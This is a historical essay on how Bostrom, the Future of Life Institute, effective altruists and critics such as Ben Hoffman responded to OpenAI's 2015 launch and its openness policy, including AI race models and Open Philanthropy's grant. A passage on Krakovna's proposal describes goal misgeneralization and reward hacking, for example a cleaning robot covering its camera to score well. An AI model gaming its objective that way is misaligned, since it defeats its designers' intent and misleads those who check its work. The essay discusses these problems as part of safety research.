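Suppose that openness brings superintelligence forward by one year and raises the risk of human extinction by half a percentage point. Suppose also that superintelligence would prevent most deaths. The earlier date would then save nearly 1 percent of the people now alive, while the extra risk would add half a percentage point to each person's chance of dying, so openness is a reasonable gamble for them. It is a much worse gamble for someone who gives equal weight to everyone who might ever live, because a year's delay barely matters over thousands or millions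 of years, while the extra extinction risk threatens all of those future lives.

People who care mostly about the present generation have another reason to favour openness. Bostrom expected a civilization with superintelligence to be so rich that a person with a tiny share of its resources would still live extremely well. Getting some share therefore matters much more to each person than how large it is. A close race makes it more likely that everyone gets something, so he thought such a race was more plausibly desirable from this point of view.

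FHI existed to study threats to humanity's entire future, and by that standard Bostrom thought a closer race seemed to have negative effects on both the control of AI and politics. He didn't say that everyone must take this longer view. The effect of faster AI development was harder to judge on the longer view, because an early superintelligence might prevent other catastrophes, such as nuclear war or an engineered plague.

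In its launch post, OpenAI wrote of benefiting "humanity as a whole" but did not say whether that included people not yet born. Altman and Alexander might therefore have agreed on every fact about AI and still disagreed about open release, though neither argued in those terms.

### What Bostrom would have shared

These are Bostrom's conclusions about the long term for each kind of openness:

| What a developer shares | His judgment | Main reasons |
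|---|---|---|
| Scientific ideas and source code | Risky near the end of the race, less so early on | Rivals catch up, and the leader can no longer afford to slow down |
| Data | Similar to ideas and code | Many data sets are useful for only one application, and some contain private information |
| Safety techniques | Good, if little else leaks out with them | Outsiders can use them and find mistakes in them |
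| Capabilities and forecasts | Mixed | Society can prepare, but rivals may race harder |
| Goals, values and governance | Generally good | Rivals have more reason to trust the developer |

He thought outsiders might be especially useful in safety research. Developers soon find out if an AI is less capable than they hoped, but they can overestimate its safety for much longer. Outsiders might correct that optimism, and they might also care more about safety, since they would get none of the credit or profit from the AI. He allowed that an unusually altruistic developer might do better without less conscientious helpers, but he warned in a note that most groups would think of themselves as unusually altruistic "whether or not they really are so."

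On this view, OpenAI had offered the wrong kinds of openness first. It promised to encourage the publication of papers and code, which Bostrom had the most doubts about. It also stated its goal publicly, which he would have welcomed. But he recommended partial openness that let outsiders check a developer's plans and help make its systems safe, and the launch post did not explain how they could do either.

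Bostrom's judgment on capabilities relied partly on the race model, and in a note he cited its finding that more transparency about teams' capabilities would, in expectation, make the race worse. In the 2013 version, the effect depends on how much skill matters relative to cutting corners. Take two teams with an enmity of 0.5 that each know their own capability. If µ is 1, so that cutting corners is a good way to get ahead, the chance of disaster is 56 percent when they keep their capabilities secret and 42 percent when they reveal them. If µ is 4, so that skill matters much more than cutting corners, the chance is 5 percent with secrecy and 12 percent with openness. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledged the first case as an exception. The risk in their model was always lowest when no team knew even its own capability, but a laboratory can hardly choose that as a policy.

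Bostrom thought openness about ideas and code might be less of a problem if superintelligence was still far away. Whatever a laboratory published in 2016 would probably have spread by the final stage anyway, so publishing it would do little to make the race closer. A laboratory could therefore benefit from being open at first and become closed later. Sutskever had proposed almost the same plan in his email.

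Bostrom then pointed out that the plan would undermine one of the main reasons for openness, which was to reassure other people that no one would keep the benefits of AI to themselves. If a laboratory can stop sharing when it likes, its openness "cannot serve as a credible commitment to share the fruits of advanced AI." In the race model, rivals who expected OpenAI to close would have no reason to lower their enmity, although they would still have used its publications to catch up. He added in a note that going from closed to open might be easier than the reverse, in which case a laboratory that started open would give up an option it might want later.

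Sutskever's plan is still coherent, because a developer can promise to share the benefits of AI while keeping its science secret. But the developer then needs a way other than publication to make the promise believable. Bostrom suggested that AI developers could own shares in one another, start joint research ventures, pledge to collaborate, or endorse the principle that advanced AI should serve the common good. He also suggested that a neutral third party monitor their progress. OpenAI's founders had publicly endorsed something like the common-good principle, but their launch post contained none of the stronger arrangements.

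Bostrom called his analysis and conclusions "tentative and preliminary." He thought openness could weaken the control of advanced AI by making the race between developers closer, but could also strengthen it by bringing in outside researchers. He did not combine these effects into a single figure or make a recommendation about OpenAI. Krakovna called the paper "thorough" that August. It covers many considerations but contains little evidence about how large any of them are. A reader with different guesses about the speed of progress or the number of developers could use the same analysis to reach a different policy.

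### What he told the Financial Times

Bostrom was somewhat more direct in an interview with the journalist John Thornhill. Thornhill (2016), in *Artificial intelligence*, a Financial Times article of 14 July, reported that Bostrom worried that AI research might be too open, when some academics feared that private companies were keeping too much of it to themselves. He was not convinced that OpenAI's commitment to the free flow of information was obviously a virtue. In his view its main strength was that it was a nonprofit with the aim of making AI benefit everyone. He therefore liked the founders' goal and legal form better than the policy that had given the laboratory its name. (All of this is Thornhill's paraphrase, so the exact degree of doubt is uncertain.)

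The remarks Thornhill quoted directly are mainly about misuse. Bostrom said he knew nobody who wanted to open-source the software for lethal autonomous weapons. He also asked whether it was good to give "potential despots" the means to protect themselves against a rebellion, such as tools for surveillance and for predicting what people will do. In the paper, these uses were exceptions to a generally favourable view of near-term openness, and the main long-term objection to openness was a closer race. Newspaper readers would probably have remembered the remark about despots better than the racing argument, which Thornhill reported as a concern that less scrupulous researchers might hurry ahead and ignore sensible precautions.

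Bostrom did not ask anyone to stop or regulate OpenAI. He told Thornhill that regulation would be premature except in areas where people were already using AI, such as self-driving cars and surveillance. Altman had asked for regulation of superhuman AI in March 2015, so Bostrom was less alarmed than Altman on this point, at least in July 2016.

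## What the Future of Life Institute published and left unsaid

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) put at least four items about OpenAI on its website in the sixteen days after the launch. Other people had written three of them, and FLI posted those without comment. The fourth was a conference report by Victoria Krakovna, one of FLI's five founders, who called the launch exciting but had some doubts about open release in the long run. No statement from FLI as an organization is known, so most of the evidence about its attitude is what it chose to publish.

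### What the site carried

On 11 December Conn posted OpenAI's announcement in full and labelled it a press release. The post doesn't show that FLI approved, because FLI had relaunched its site in October to cover news and research on AI and other large risks, and a well-funded new AI laboratory was news.

On 17 December, the day Scott Alexander published his essay on Slate Star Codex, FLI reposted it in full, credited to "a guest blogger." Alexander argued that open release would let the most careless developer set the pace, and wrote that OpenAI looked like "an act of desperation." He also quoted the launch post as promising AI "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible," but the copy FLI had posted six days earlier includes the word "safely." Alexander may have cut the word when he joined phrases from two paragraphs with an ellipsis, or OpenAI may already have edited its page. Either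 way, people who read only the essay would have missed a condition that bears on its argument.

The third item, on 21 December, was Shelly Fan's interview with OpenAI's Andrej Karpathy for the website SingularityHUB. *Inside OpenAI* (Fan, 2015) quotes him as saying that the laboratory was "not currently actively working on AI safety." FLI had spent much of the year funding AI safety research, but it did not comment on the remark.

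The three posts gave readers OpenAI's own account, a critic's attack and an insider's answers. FLI may have chosen them for balance, or it may have just posted whatever was interesting and available.

Krakovna attended the machine learning conference in Montreal during the week of the launch. Her report, *Highlights and impressions from NIPS conference on machine learning* (Krakovna 2015), appeared on 27 December and is mostly about the talks there. Near the end she wrote that it was "exciting" to see two new AI start-ups, OpenAI and a smaller company called Geometric Intelligence. She thought OpenAI's intention to open-source its research was "clearly good in the short and medium term," but raised "some concerns in the long run when getting closer to general AI." Six days after the report appeared, Sutskever described much the same timetable to Musk in private, and Bostrom reached a similar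 view in his 2016 paper. Krakovna, however, wrote only a paragraph on the subject and gave no argument for her view.

She added that OpenAI would decide what to open-source case by case, citing Karpathy's remark that it was not obliged to share everything. Karpathy had promised slightly less. According to Fan, he said OpenAI would share by default, and that if it made a discovery with serious potential for harm, "we'd have to talk about it."

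Early in 2016 FLI reposted MIRI's January and February newsletters, each with a brief, neutral item about OpenAI. But two year-end articles by FLI's own staff don't mention the laboratory. Richard Mallah, the institute's director of AI projects, left it out of *The Top A.I. Breakthroughs of 2015*, which is unsurprising because the laboratory had not produced any research. The omission from FLI's review of the year, published on 31 December, is more noticeable. Conn opened the review with a Washington Post article about how the "beneficial AI movement" had gone mainstream, praised Musk's gift, and mentioned Sutskever's talk at an FLI dinner, but did not mention that the two men had just started a laboratory together. However, the review was mainly a list of FLI's own activities, and OpenAI was not one of them. Conn also mentioned two articles on the site with takeaways from the Montreal conference,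 one of which was probably Krakovna's.

On 12 January 2016, the Future of Life Institute published *The Future of AI*, a report on a symposium at New York University where Eric Schmidt, the chairman of Google's parent company, proposed three goals for the field. One was that AI research and development should be "open, responsible and socially engaged." Demis Hassabis of DeepMind echoed the goals, although he had warned Musk by email ten days earlier that openness was no panacea. These positions are consistent, since almost anyone can support openness in general without agreeing to publish code. The report didn't discuss what "open" meant.

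### Tegmark, Tallinn, Russell and Aguirre

FLI founders Max Tegmark, Jaan Tallinn and Anthony Aguirre made no known statement about the launch from December 2015 to the end of 2016, and neither did Stuart Russell, who sat on FLI's scientific advisory board. These four were among the people best placed to comment.

Tegmark (2016) came closest to the subject in *The Wisdom Race Is Heating Up*, an essay that FLI posted on 7 January. He described a race between the power of technology and the wisdom with which people manage it. He thought wisdom had gained ground in 2015, partly because "many millions of dollars" in donations were paying for research on keeping AI beneficial. He didn't mention OpenAI, which would have been an awkward example because its founders' stated aims belonged on the side of wisdom, but the research they had announced would mostly add to technology's power. He had written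 the essay for Edge.org, a website that asks a group of thinkers one question each year, and may have finished it before OpenAI's launch on 11 December.

On 17 April, Danaylov (2016) published a 75-minute interview with Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, titled *Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn on AI and the Singularity*. The listed topics include DeepMind's Go program and whether AI will take off quickly or slowly, but not OpenAI, though Tallinn could have mentioned it in passing. The *MIRI December 2016 Newsletter* (Future of Life Institute, 2016), posted on FLI's site, records that in 2016 Russell talked about AI risk with the writer Sam Harris and answered questions about the future of AI. These interviews are the most likely places to find an opinion of OpenAI, so it would be wrong to conclude that the four men had nothing to say about it.

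### What FLI's ties to the founders can explain

Musk was co-chair of OpenAI, a member of FLI's scientific advisory board and, in the words of The Kurzweil Library, "the principal funder" of FLI. GiveWell noted that his $10 million was for FLI to pass on to researchers. The gift therefore did not mainly subsidize FLI's own staff, but it made FLI an important source of grants. FLI had awarded $7 million in what it called a first round, and some of that came from another donor, so at least $3 million of Musk's gift remained.

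FLI's tie to Sutskever was much weaker. He was one of four speakers at the dinner for journalists on 29 June 2015, along with Tallinn, Russell and the AI researcher Murray Shanahan. He therefore knew people at FLI, and may have been friends with some of them, but FLI did not depend on him.

Gratitude to Musk, or worry about the next grant, could explain why FLI didn't criticize OpenAI in its own name. These motives don't explain why FLI republished an essay from Alexander's blog that names Musk and argues that his new project could help to destroy humanity, although a guest post did let FLI air the criticism without committing anyone there to it. They also don't explain why FLI didn't officially praise OpenAI, which would have been an easy way to please a donor.

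FLI's position among the AI laboratories may explain both omissions. Its main achievement was getting rival researchers to sign the same letters. According to Conn, the signatories of its open letter against autonomous weapons that summer included Hassabis of DeepMind, Yann LeCun of Facebook, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Peter Norvig of Google. If FLI had endorsed OpenAI, it might have seemed to favour one competitor over the others, and if it had condemned OpenAI, it would have lost some of its access to OpenAI. FLI did sometimes take sides, and was working with a campaign to stigmatize nuclear weapons production by identifying the companies that invested in it. But Conn's review includes no public judgment by FLI on a particular AI laboratory.

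FLI also still had trouble getting researchers to discuss long-term risk at all. In *Transcript*, Conn (2016) recalled watching four White House symposia on AI in the summer of 2016, where speakers kept insisting that talks should be only about short-term issues. She was introducing an interview with Dario Amodei, who had by then joined OpenAI and written about AI accidents. FLI later interviewed another OpenAI researcher, Ian Goodfellow, about the year's progress. People like Amodei were useful allies, so FLI had a reason to be tactful besides Musk's money.

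The founders may also have disagreed with one another or had no firm view. Any of these explanations could account for the silence, and no one at FLI is known to have given a reason for it.

### Krakovna's "Clopen AI"

Krakovna returned to the subject of openness in her August 2016 essay "Clopen AI." In mathematics, a "clopen" set is both closed and open, and she wanted something similar for AI research. She thought complete secrecy and complete openness were both "really bad." She wrote that many people were "justifiably afraid" that one company would create human-level AI and decide its values, while others feared what would happen if anybody could misuse it. She proposed deciding separately how open to be about each kind of information.

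Krakovna divided the information into two categories. Strategic information includes a developer's goals, forecasts, timelines and ethics board membership. Technical information includes research papers, data and source code. She accepted Bostrom's view that strategic openness is probably good in both the short and long term, while technical openness is good at first but may later make a race more dangerous. Bostrom was more doubtful than this about publishing forecasts. Krakovna added a finer division of the technical category.

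She thought papers and data were more necessary for research than code, and less dangerous to share because the code is hard to reconstruct from them. Even a specialist who has read the paper on a neural network may fail to reproduce its results. The network's performance can depend on differences between computers and on hyperparameters, settings that researchers choose by trial and error, such as how much the network changes at each training step.

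This is a good reason to think papers are safer than code in the hands of amateurs. It is less reassuring about a race, because the competitors who matter most employ people who are good at reproducing papers. If such a team needs three months to rebuild a system from a paper, publishing only the paper protects the leader for three months. Bostrom, who was mainly concerned with the leader's margin, put scientific ideas and code in the same category.

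Krakovna did not want to withhold all code either. Researchers share code to get recognition and to let others check their results, and she thought a ban would be impractical. She also thought that publishing some code would make AI safer. She therefore proposed publishing the objective function, which defines the system's goal, but not the optimization code, which determines how the system reaches it. The public could then check whether the objective was "sufficiently representative of society's values."

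### Whether the objective can be separated from the rest

In a deep learning program, the two parts are easy to separate. The objective is usually a formula, L, that measures how badly the network is doing. Training changes the network's internal numbers, θ, so as to make L smaller. In the simplest method, each step replaces θ with

θ − η∇L,

where ∇L is the direction in which L increases fastest and η is the size of the step. A company could publish the few lines that compute L and keep the rest to itself.

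But people can learn very little from L alone. A common formula for training a network to recognize images is L = −log p, where p is the probability the network gave to the correct label. L is about 0.1 if p is 0.9, and about 2.3 if p is 0.1. The formula is the same whether the labels are the names of diseases or of political dissidents, so people would also need the data to find out what the network is for. Krakovna thought data fairly safe to share, so she could answer this objection by publishing both, except where the data are private.

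A harder problem is that a network can score perfectly on its objective and still have learned a different goal. Suppose a company trains a robot to find the exit in a thousand mazes, and every exit happens to have a green door. The robot could learn to look for exits or to look for green doors. Either way, it would always succeed in training, and the published objective and data would be identical. The difference would appear only in a building where the green door leads to a cupboard. Alignment researchers later called this failure goal misgeneralization.

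FLI had already published a description of the underlying difficulty by Mallah, who wrote that deep learning systems acquire knowledge that nobody programs in and that may not even be explicitly represented inside the system. Someone who wanted to know what the robot had learned would therefore have to study θ, which might be millions of numbers. Krakovna wrote in her report from Montreal that she researched interpretability, the attempt to make the workings of AI systems understandable to people, and that the experts there couldn't agree on what the word meant.

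Even a readable objective may contain mistakes that readers don't notice. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), published two months before Krakovna's essay, attributed two of its five research problems to the wrong objective function. One is reward hacking, in which a system gets a high score in a way its designers did not intend. A cleaning robot that earns points whenever its camera shows no dirt could cover the camera. Publishing the objective would let more people look for such loopholes, which supports her proposal, but they would have to find them before the robot did.

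The proposal works best for systems that use an explicit objective while they are running, such as a chess program that scores positions and picks the best move. It would also expose a company that explicitly built a bad aim into its program, for example by rewarding an assistant for the advertising revenue it brings in. That would help with Hibbard's worry about owners who use AI to manipulate people. The proposal does much less for the control problem, where the developer has good intentions but the system does something else.

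Withholding the optimization code might not protect much either if it means only the training method, because the rule above is in textbooks and researchers at the Montreal conference were presenting improved versions of it. Krakovna probably meant the rest of the system too, and a working combination of network design, settings and training code could be valuable. But her list of technical information doesn't include the trained numbers, θ. Anyone who had θ and the network design could run the system without the training code, so her proposal would have to include withholding θ as well.

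### Joint guidelines, and whose view it was

Krakovna ended by suggesting that the leading AI companies jointly write guidelines on what to share in the short and long term. She admitted that either openness or secrecy is hard to enforce because it is difficult to check how much a company is sharing, but she saw "not much downside" in stating what people should expect.

There is a good argument for joint guidelines, though she didn't spell it out. A laboratory that stops publishing on its own may lose researchers who want their work to be public, which was Sutskever's reason for staying open at first. If all the leading laboratories held back the same things, none would lose researchers to the others for that reason. A company could still break the agreement unnoticed, because outsiders can't see what it withholds. The essay included no draft guidelines and didn't propose anyone to organize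 them.

FLI added a note that it posts op-eds to encourage discussion and that they "do not necessarily represent FLI's opinions or views." It put a very similar note on its interview with Goodfellow and Mallah, so the wording was probably standard and not a sign that the other founders disliked her argument. Still, the most detailed discussion of openness by an FLI founder was officially only her own opinion. By December 2016 she had joined the safety team at DeepMind, which would have been one of the companies writing the guidelines.

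## Effective altruists: the 2015 record, a grant and an objection in 2017

Effective altruists left almost no public record of their reaction to OpenAI's launch. Web searches for Effective Altruism Forum posts, open threads and newsletters from the time turn up no discussion of the launch. The first major judgment by an effective altruist organization came in March 2017, when Open Philanthropy recommended a $30 million grant to OpenAI and Open Philanthropy's executive director joined OpenAI's board. Within weeks, the blogger Ben Hoffman argued that OpenAI was making humanity less safe. An OpenAI researcher was among those who replied to him.

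### What the newsletters covered instead

The *EA Newsletter* (2015) of 14 December went to 6,522 subscribers three days after the launch but did not mention OpenAI. It had plenty of other AI news, including the new research centre at Cambridge, MIRI's fundraiser, jobs at FHI, and a review of careers in AI research by 80,000 Hours, which advises people on how to do good through their work. It also covered a huge donation by Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan, so the launch of a $1 billion nonprofit would have fit. The editors may have finished the issue before 11 December.

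*The EA Newsletter and Open Thread January 2016* (2016) linked to a Bloomberg article about billionaires, including Musk and Thiel, who were giving according to effective altruist principles. It didn't mention OpenAI, which both men had just promised to fund. In the comments on the Forum, one reader posted a long list of projects to choose between for the next two years. Several concerned AI safety, but none involved OpenAI.

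There may still be a passing remark about OpenAI somewhere, such as in *The Effective Altruism Newsletter and Open Thread 15*, from the week of the launch. Effective altruists also talked on Facebook, and 80,000 Hours may have commented on its own website, which the searches did not cover. The newsletters show only that their editors didn't treat OpenAI as important news for effective altruists.

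GiveWell is not known to have commented on the launch either. Its survey of AI risk had come out four months earlier. On 23 December 2015 the staff of Open Philanthropy, then part of GiveWell, suggested eight organizations to individual donors, and none worked on AI. But they chose groups that could use small gifts, which a laboratory with $1 billion in pledges hardly needed. They also mentioned in passing that they gave AI risk a higher priority than nuclear weapons.

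In April 2016 Open Philanthropy announced that AI risk would be a major priority that year. One employee, Daniel Dewey, would work on it full-time, and Holden Karnofsky and Nick Beckstead would spend much of their time on it. On 6 May, in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) explained that he was mainly interested in "transformative" AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Open Philanthropy wasn't sure it would find any "very large funding opportunities" in the field in 2016, but it found one in March 2017.

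By then the AI-risk community was already familiar with OpenAI. In an October question session on the Effective Altruism Forum, MIRI's staff praised the work of several OpenAI researchers (MIRI, 2016). In its November newsletter, MIRI (2016) reported attending OpenAI's first "unconference," a meeting whose participants set the program. This was at least a modest form of the contact that Soares had looked forward to on launch day.

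### The grant and the board seat

Open Philanthropy (2017) recommended giving OpenAI $10 million a year for three years to spend as it liked. Karnofsky would join the board and, with one other director, oversee OpenAI's work on safety and governance. The same terms appear in Good Ventures' *OpenAI — General Support* (2017), the record kept by the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. OpenAI had originally asked about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy responded with this larger proposal.

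The grant was 3 percent of the $1 billion that OpenAI's donors had pledged, but about 30 times the 2015 budget of either MIRI or FHI. Open Philanthropy thought the money would probably do some good by itself, but its case for the grant depended on the partnership.

Open Philanthropy wanted to be close to an organization outside academia and government that was explicitly trying to build transformative AI, was advancing the state of the art, and employed top researchers. It thought OpenAI and DeepMind fitted this description best. It argued that such organizations would be essential for making safety research respectable, giving people somewhere to do it, and shaping policy if transformative AI seemed near. Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week and to encourage alignment research "to the extent that there is promising work to be done," along with basic research and the study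 of future policy problems.

Open Philanthropy expected readers to ask why it was giving OpenAI so much more than the groups that worked only on AI risk. It answered that work on AI risk would matter most if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, and that OpenAI would then probably be an "extraordinarily important organization" with far more influence than those groups. Open Philanthropy was willing to spend a lot for a small chance of a very large effect.

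Suppose, for example, that OpenAI has a 10 percent chance of becoming that important, and that Karnofsky's presence would then lower the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point. The grant would lower the overall risk by a tenth of a point, which is a bargain at $30 million if the catastrophe is human extinction. But if the grant also helps OpenAI speed up a race, and this adds two tenths of a point, it does more harm than good. Open Philanthropy published no such figures and did not discuss whether its money or name might speed up capabilities research.

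Open Philanthropy wrote that it had disagreed with how OpenAI described the risks at its launch, particularly the emphasis on distributing AI broadly. It thought broad distribution might turn out to reduce the risks, but so might keeping some breakthroughs secure to prevent accidents or misuse. It added that OpenAI had since published material consistent with the case for security, and that it was "no longer aware of any clear disagreements," though it expected some in future. Alexander's essay against open release is one of only three sources that Open Philanthropy listed.

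This is the only known evidence of what Open Philanthropy thought of the launch, and it was written 15 months afterwards. It is more reliable than a memory from six years later, but OpenAI's staff reviewed the text before publication, so the disagreement may have been sharper than the text shows. Open Philanthropy shared Musk's worry about misuse but doubted his remedy. In August 2015 GiveWell had written that using AI for war or social control might be as serious a danger as losing control of it.

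The grant therefore doesn't show that Open Philanthropy approved of the founding. Someone who thought OpenAI should never have been founded could still want a seat on its board. A participant in a later Forum thread, *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, said it was a misunderstanding to think the grant had helped create OpenAI. According to the same thread, Altman's attitude was that he would love Open Philanthropy to join, but "no worries if not." Open Philanthropy did gain influence, at least on paper. A little over two years after its founding, OpenAI listed Karnofsky as one of four directors, with Brockman, Sutskever and Altman.

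Open Philanthropy also disclosed that Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both OpenAI researchers, were its technical advisors and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Amodei was already advising Open Philanthropy in August 2015, before OpenAI existed, so the grant did not create its ties to him. These relationships still affect how much weight Open Philanthropy's judgment deserves, because it based its choice of OpenAI and DeepMind "in large part" on the views of its technical advisors, at least two of whom worked at OpenAI. It had also talked to other AI laboratories and to safety organizations, but didn't publish what they said.

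### Hoffman's argument

Hoffman published *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* in early April. The title's conclusion applied only if people could already do something about the risks of superintelligence, and he wrote that he wouldn't be surprised to change his mind.

In the first, OpenAI and DeepMind are doing research that leads towards superintelligence. Hoffman believed that DeepMind had once been far enough ahead of everybody else to stop and check its work if it came close to something dangerous. OpenAI was now a credible close competitor, which gave DeepMind a reason to hurry and made it more dangerous than before. By publishing its results, OpenAI also helped other competitors catch up, and some of them might care less about safety than either laboratory.

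Hoffman feared that even two well-meaning teams could push each other into disaster if they expected a hard takeoff. One team worries that the other will release an unsafe superintelligence, so it skips some precautions to get there first. The other team sees this, trusts itself more than its rival, and hurries too. Teams in FHI's race model cut corners because they would rather win than see a rival succeed, whereas Hoffman's teams do so because they don't expect the rival's AI to be safe. A chance to inspect each other's precautions might reassure them, but a promise to share the benefits wouldn't.

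In the second case, which Hoffman thought more likely, the two laboratories' research has little to do with superintelligence. OpenAI's publications are then harmless and probably do a lot of good, but presenting ordinary AI research as a way to make superintelligence safe draws money, attention and recruits away from places like MIRI and FHI. Hoffman's example was the grant, which he said was Open Philanthropy's largest ever and exceeded its recent grants to MIRI, FHI, FLI and a centre at Berkeley combined. He was also concerned that much of Karnofsky's time would now go to OpenAI.

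The second case is weaker when applied to money than to people's time. Open Philanthropy had written that it was reluctant to provide too much of any one organization's budget, and that this was already more of a problem with its other grantees in the field. If it had turned OpenAI down, the $30 million would not necessarily have gone to MIRI. Karnofsky's working hours, however, were limited.

Hoffman also reported that he had talked to many people in the AI-risk community and found nobody who would defend OpenAI "as conceived" as their own opinion. These were private conversations with people he knew, and Goertzel, for one, had publicly called OpenAI a very good thing. But if the report is accurate, the optimism Soares expressed in 2015 was hard to find in Hoffman's circle by 2017.

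### Was it a race between two?

One commenter said the premise was wrong. Facebook, Google Brain, Microsoft and Baidu all had large AI research groups before OpenAI existed, and Facebook's group described its aim as human-level intelligence. Hoffman conceded that he might have been misled about DeepMind's importance, and pointed out that Open Philanthropy seemed to share his view. The commenter's objection counts against both Hoffman and Open Philanthropy.

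In the race model, a team with no rivals can take full precautions. With the settings used earlier (µ = 1 and an enmity of 0.5), adding a second team creates a 42 percent chance of disaster, while adding a sixth raises the chance only from 67 to 72 percent. If the commenter was right, OpenAI joined a race that was already dangerous and made it slightly more so.

Andrew Schreiber, another commenter, agreed that an arms race was coming but thought OpenAI's part in it was "massively dwarfed by AlphaGo." He expected governments in Asia to respond to DeepMind's victory over the Go champion Lee Sedol by investing heavily in AI, whether or not a laboratory in California slowed down. He hoped for faster safety research, perhaps a set of safety tests that anyone could use, and considered OpenAI a "massive boon" for this. His explanation is plausible, but OpenAI could still have added to the race,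 and the free safety tests did not yet exist.

Christiano replied on 4 April, speaking for himself and not for OpenAI. He agreed that more groups are harder to coordinate than fewer, but thought Hoffman exaggerated the effect. He considered an additional group with good enough intentions nearly as likely to improve coordination as to worsen it. He then asked Hoffman to imagine being in Musk's position and believing that Google and DeepMind would probably do something destructive, and asked whether he would really let them proceed because another competitor makes things worse, all else being equal.

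Hoffman's argument assumes that DeepMind would have used a comfortable lead to be careful, which Musk didn't trust it to do. Hoffman answered on a different point, that if OpenAI was only one laboratory among many, its main effect was to use up attention that safety research needed. Neither of them offered evidence about how DeepMind would behave with a long lead, and the disagreement can't be settled without it.

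### Was OpenAI working on the right problem?

Christiano also disagreed that research on current systems was a distraction. He thought people should try to align "prosaic" AI, his term for AI built with existing machine learning methods, before asking everyone to support a much more difficult approach. He gave his own line of research about a 50 percent chance of working and said MIRI's researchers thought it obviously wouldn't work.

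Hoffman thought MIRI was more than 50 percent likely to be right that general AI would need a different kind of safety work. The blogger Sarah Constantin went further, expecting the real problem to require whole new fields of mathematics or computer science. She called the belief that AI safety is much like ordinary machine learning "a *dangerously seductive meme*." She thought it was seductive because people who held it could work on the world's most important problem without hurting their careers, and she feared that a large grant to the most visible laboratory would spread it.

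Jeffrey Ladish saw the same visibility as an advantage. He argued that AI researchers respect people who make progress in their field, so safety advocates at OpenAI could change the field's culture in a way that MIRI and FHI could not. In reply to a similar comment, Hoffman said that researchers must do safety work, not merely speak well of it. A famous laboratory might both bring more people into AI safety and steer most of them towards the easier problems.

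Constantin also complained that the grant looked like "nepotism" from the outside. Open Philanthropy had published no comparison of organizations working on AI safety. GiveWell tried to find the charities that did the most good, but this grant seemed to go to the organization that Open Philanthropy thought it could best influence. Outsiders can't easily check influence exercised in private. A blogger writing as Aceso Under Glass, who disclosed a friendship with Amodei, answered that most of the other big AI laboratories belonged to companies or governments and couldn't accept donations. That explains why Open Philanthropy chose OpenAI over Google, but not why it preferred a board seat to alternatives such as more university research.

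In *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, a follow-up later that month, Hoffman (2017) suggested that OpenAI's real gain was approval. He reasoned that if $10 million a year meant little to a laboratory with such rich backers, it must have wanted something else, and he thought the two organizations were giving each other "mutual validation." Altman's reported indifference to whether the deal went through fits the idea that the money mattered little, but it doesn't show that he wanted an endorsement.

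### What had changed since the launch

In December 2015 OpenAI's defenders had argued that giving AI to everyone would make the world safer. By April 2017 some who answered Hoffman on his blog argued instead that OpenAI wouldn't do anything so reckless. One said Sutskever and Brockman had stated explicitly that they would not release dangerous work. Another said people close to the laboratory agreed it was open in name only. Christiano thought a promise to publish everything could become a problem, and would have preferred OpenAI to communicate differently. OpenAI now described its mission as building safe AI and spreading its benefits widely, whereas in its launch post it had written of distributing AI itself.

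Hoffman called this "strategic ambiguity." Musk had recently told a conference at Asilomar, in California, that AI needed to be democratized, and Hoffman didn't see why he should believe the reassurances if OpenAI's co-chair apparently didn't. Christiano replied that Musk saw broad access and alignment as separate requirements and didn't expect the first to produce the second. On LessWrong, a commenter on the cross-posted *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* still agreed with Musk's original argument that OpenAI was a safeguard against a Google monopoly, but wished it were outside the United States.

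Hoffman acknowledged that some of OpenAI's staff had done real work on alignment, as Soares had hoped. But Open Philanthropy wrote that most of OpenAI's research was still about advancing the state of the art, and Christiano conceded that the laboratory was "not investing much in alignment." By then OpenAI had also released Gym and Universe, free tools for training and testing AI systems. A LessWrong commenter thought the tools had probably made the world slightly worse by speeding up AI progress, though the reputation they earned OpenAI might make up for this if OpenAI used that reputation to promote safety.

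The fear of a race had become more definite, with named competitors and an account of how they might provoke each other. The first evidence against it came soon afterwards, on 21 June 2017, when Aceso Under Glass returned to Hoffman's blog with a link to joint safety research by OpenAI and DeepMind on training AI systems from human preferences. The collaboration counts somewhat against Hoffman's picture of two rivals, and against Yudkowsky's claim in 2021 that the launch had damaged the spirit of cooperation in AI. However, one project can't show that either laboratory would slow down for the other when it mattered.
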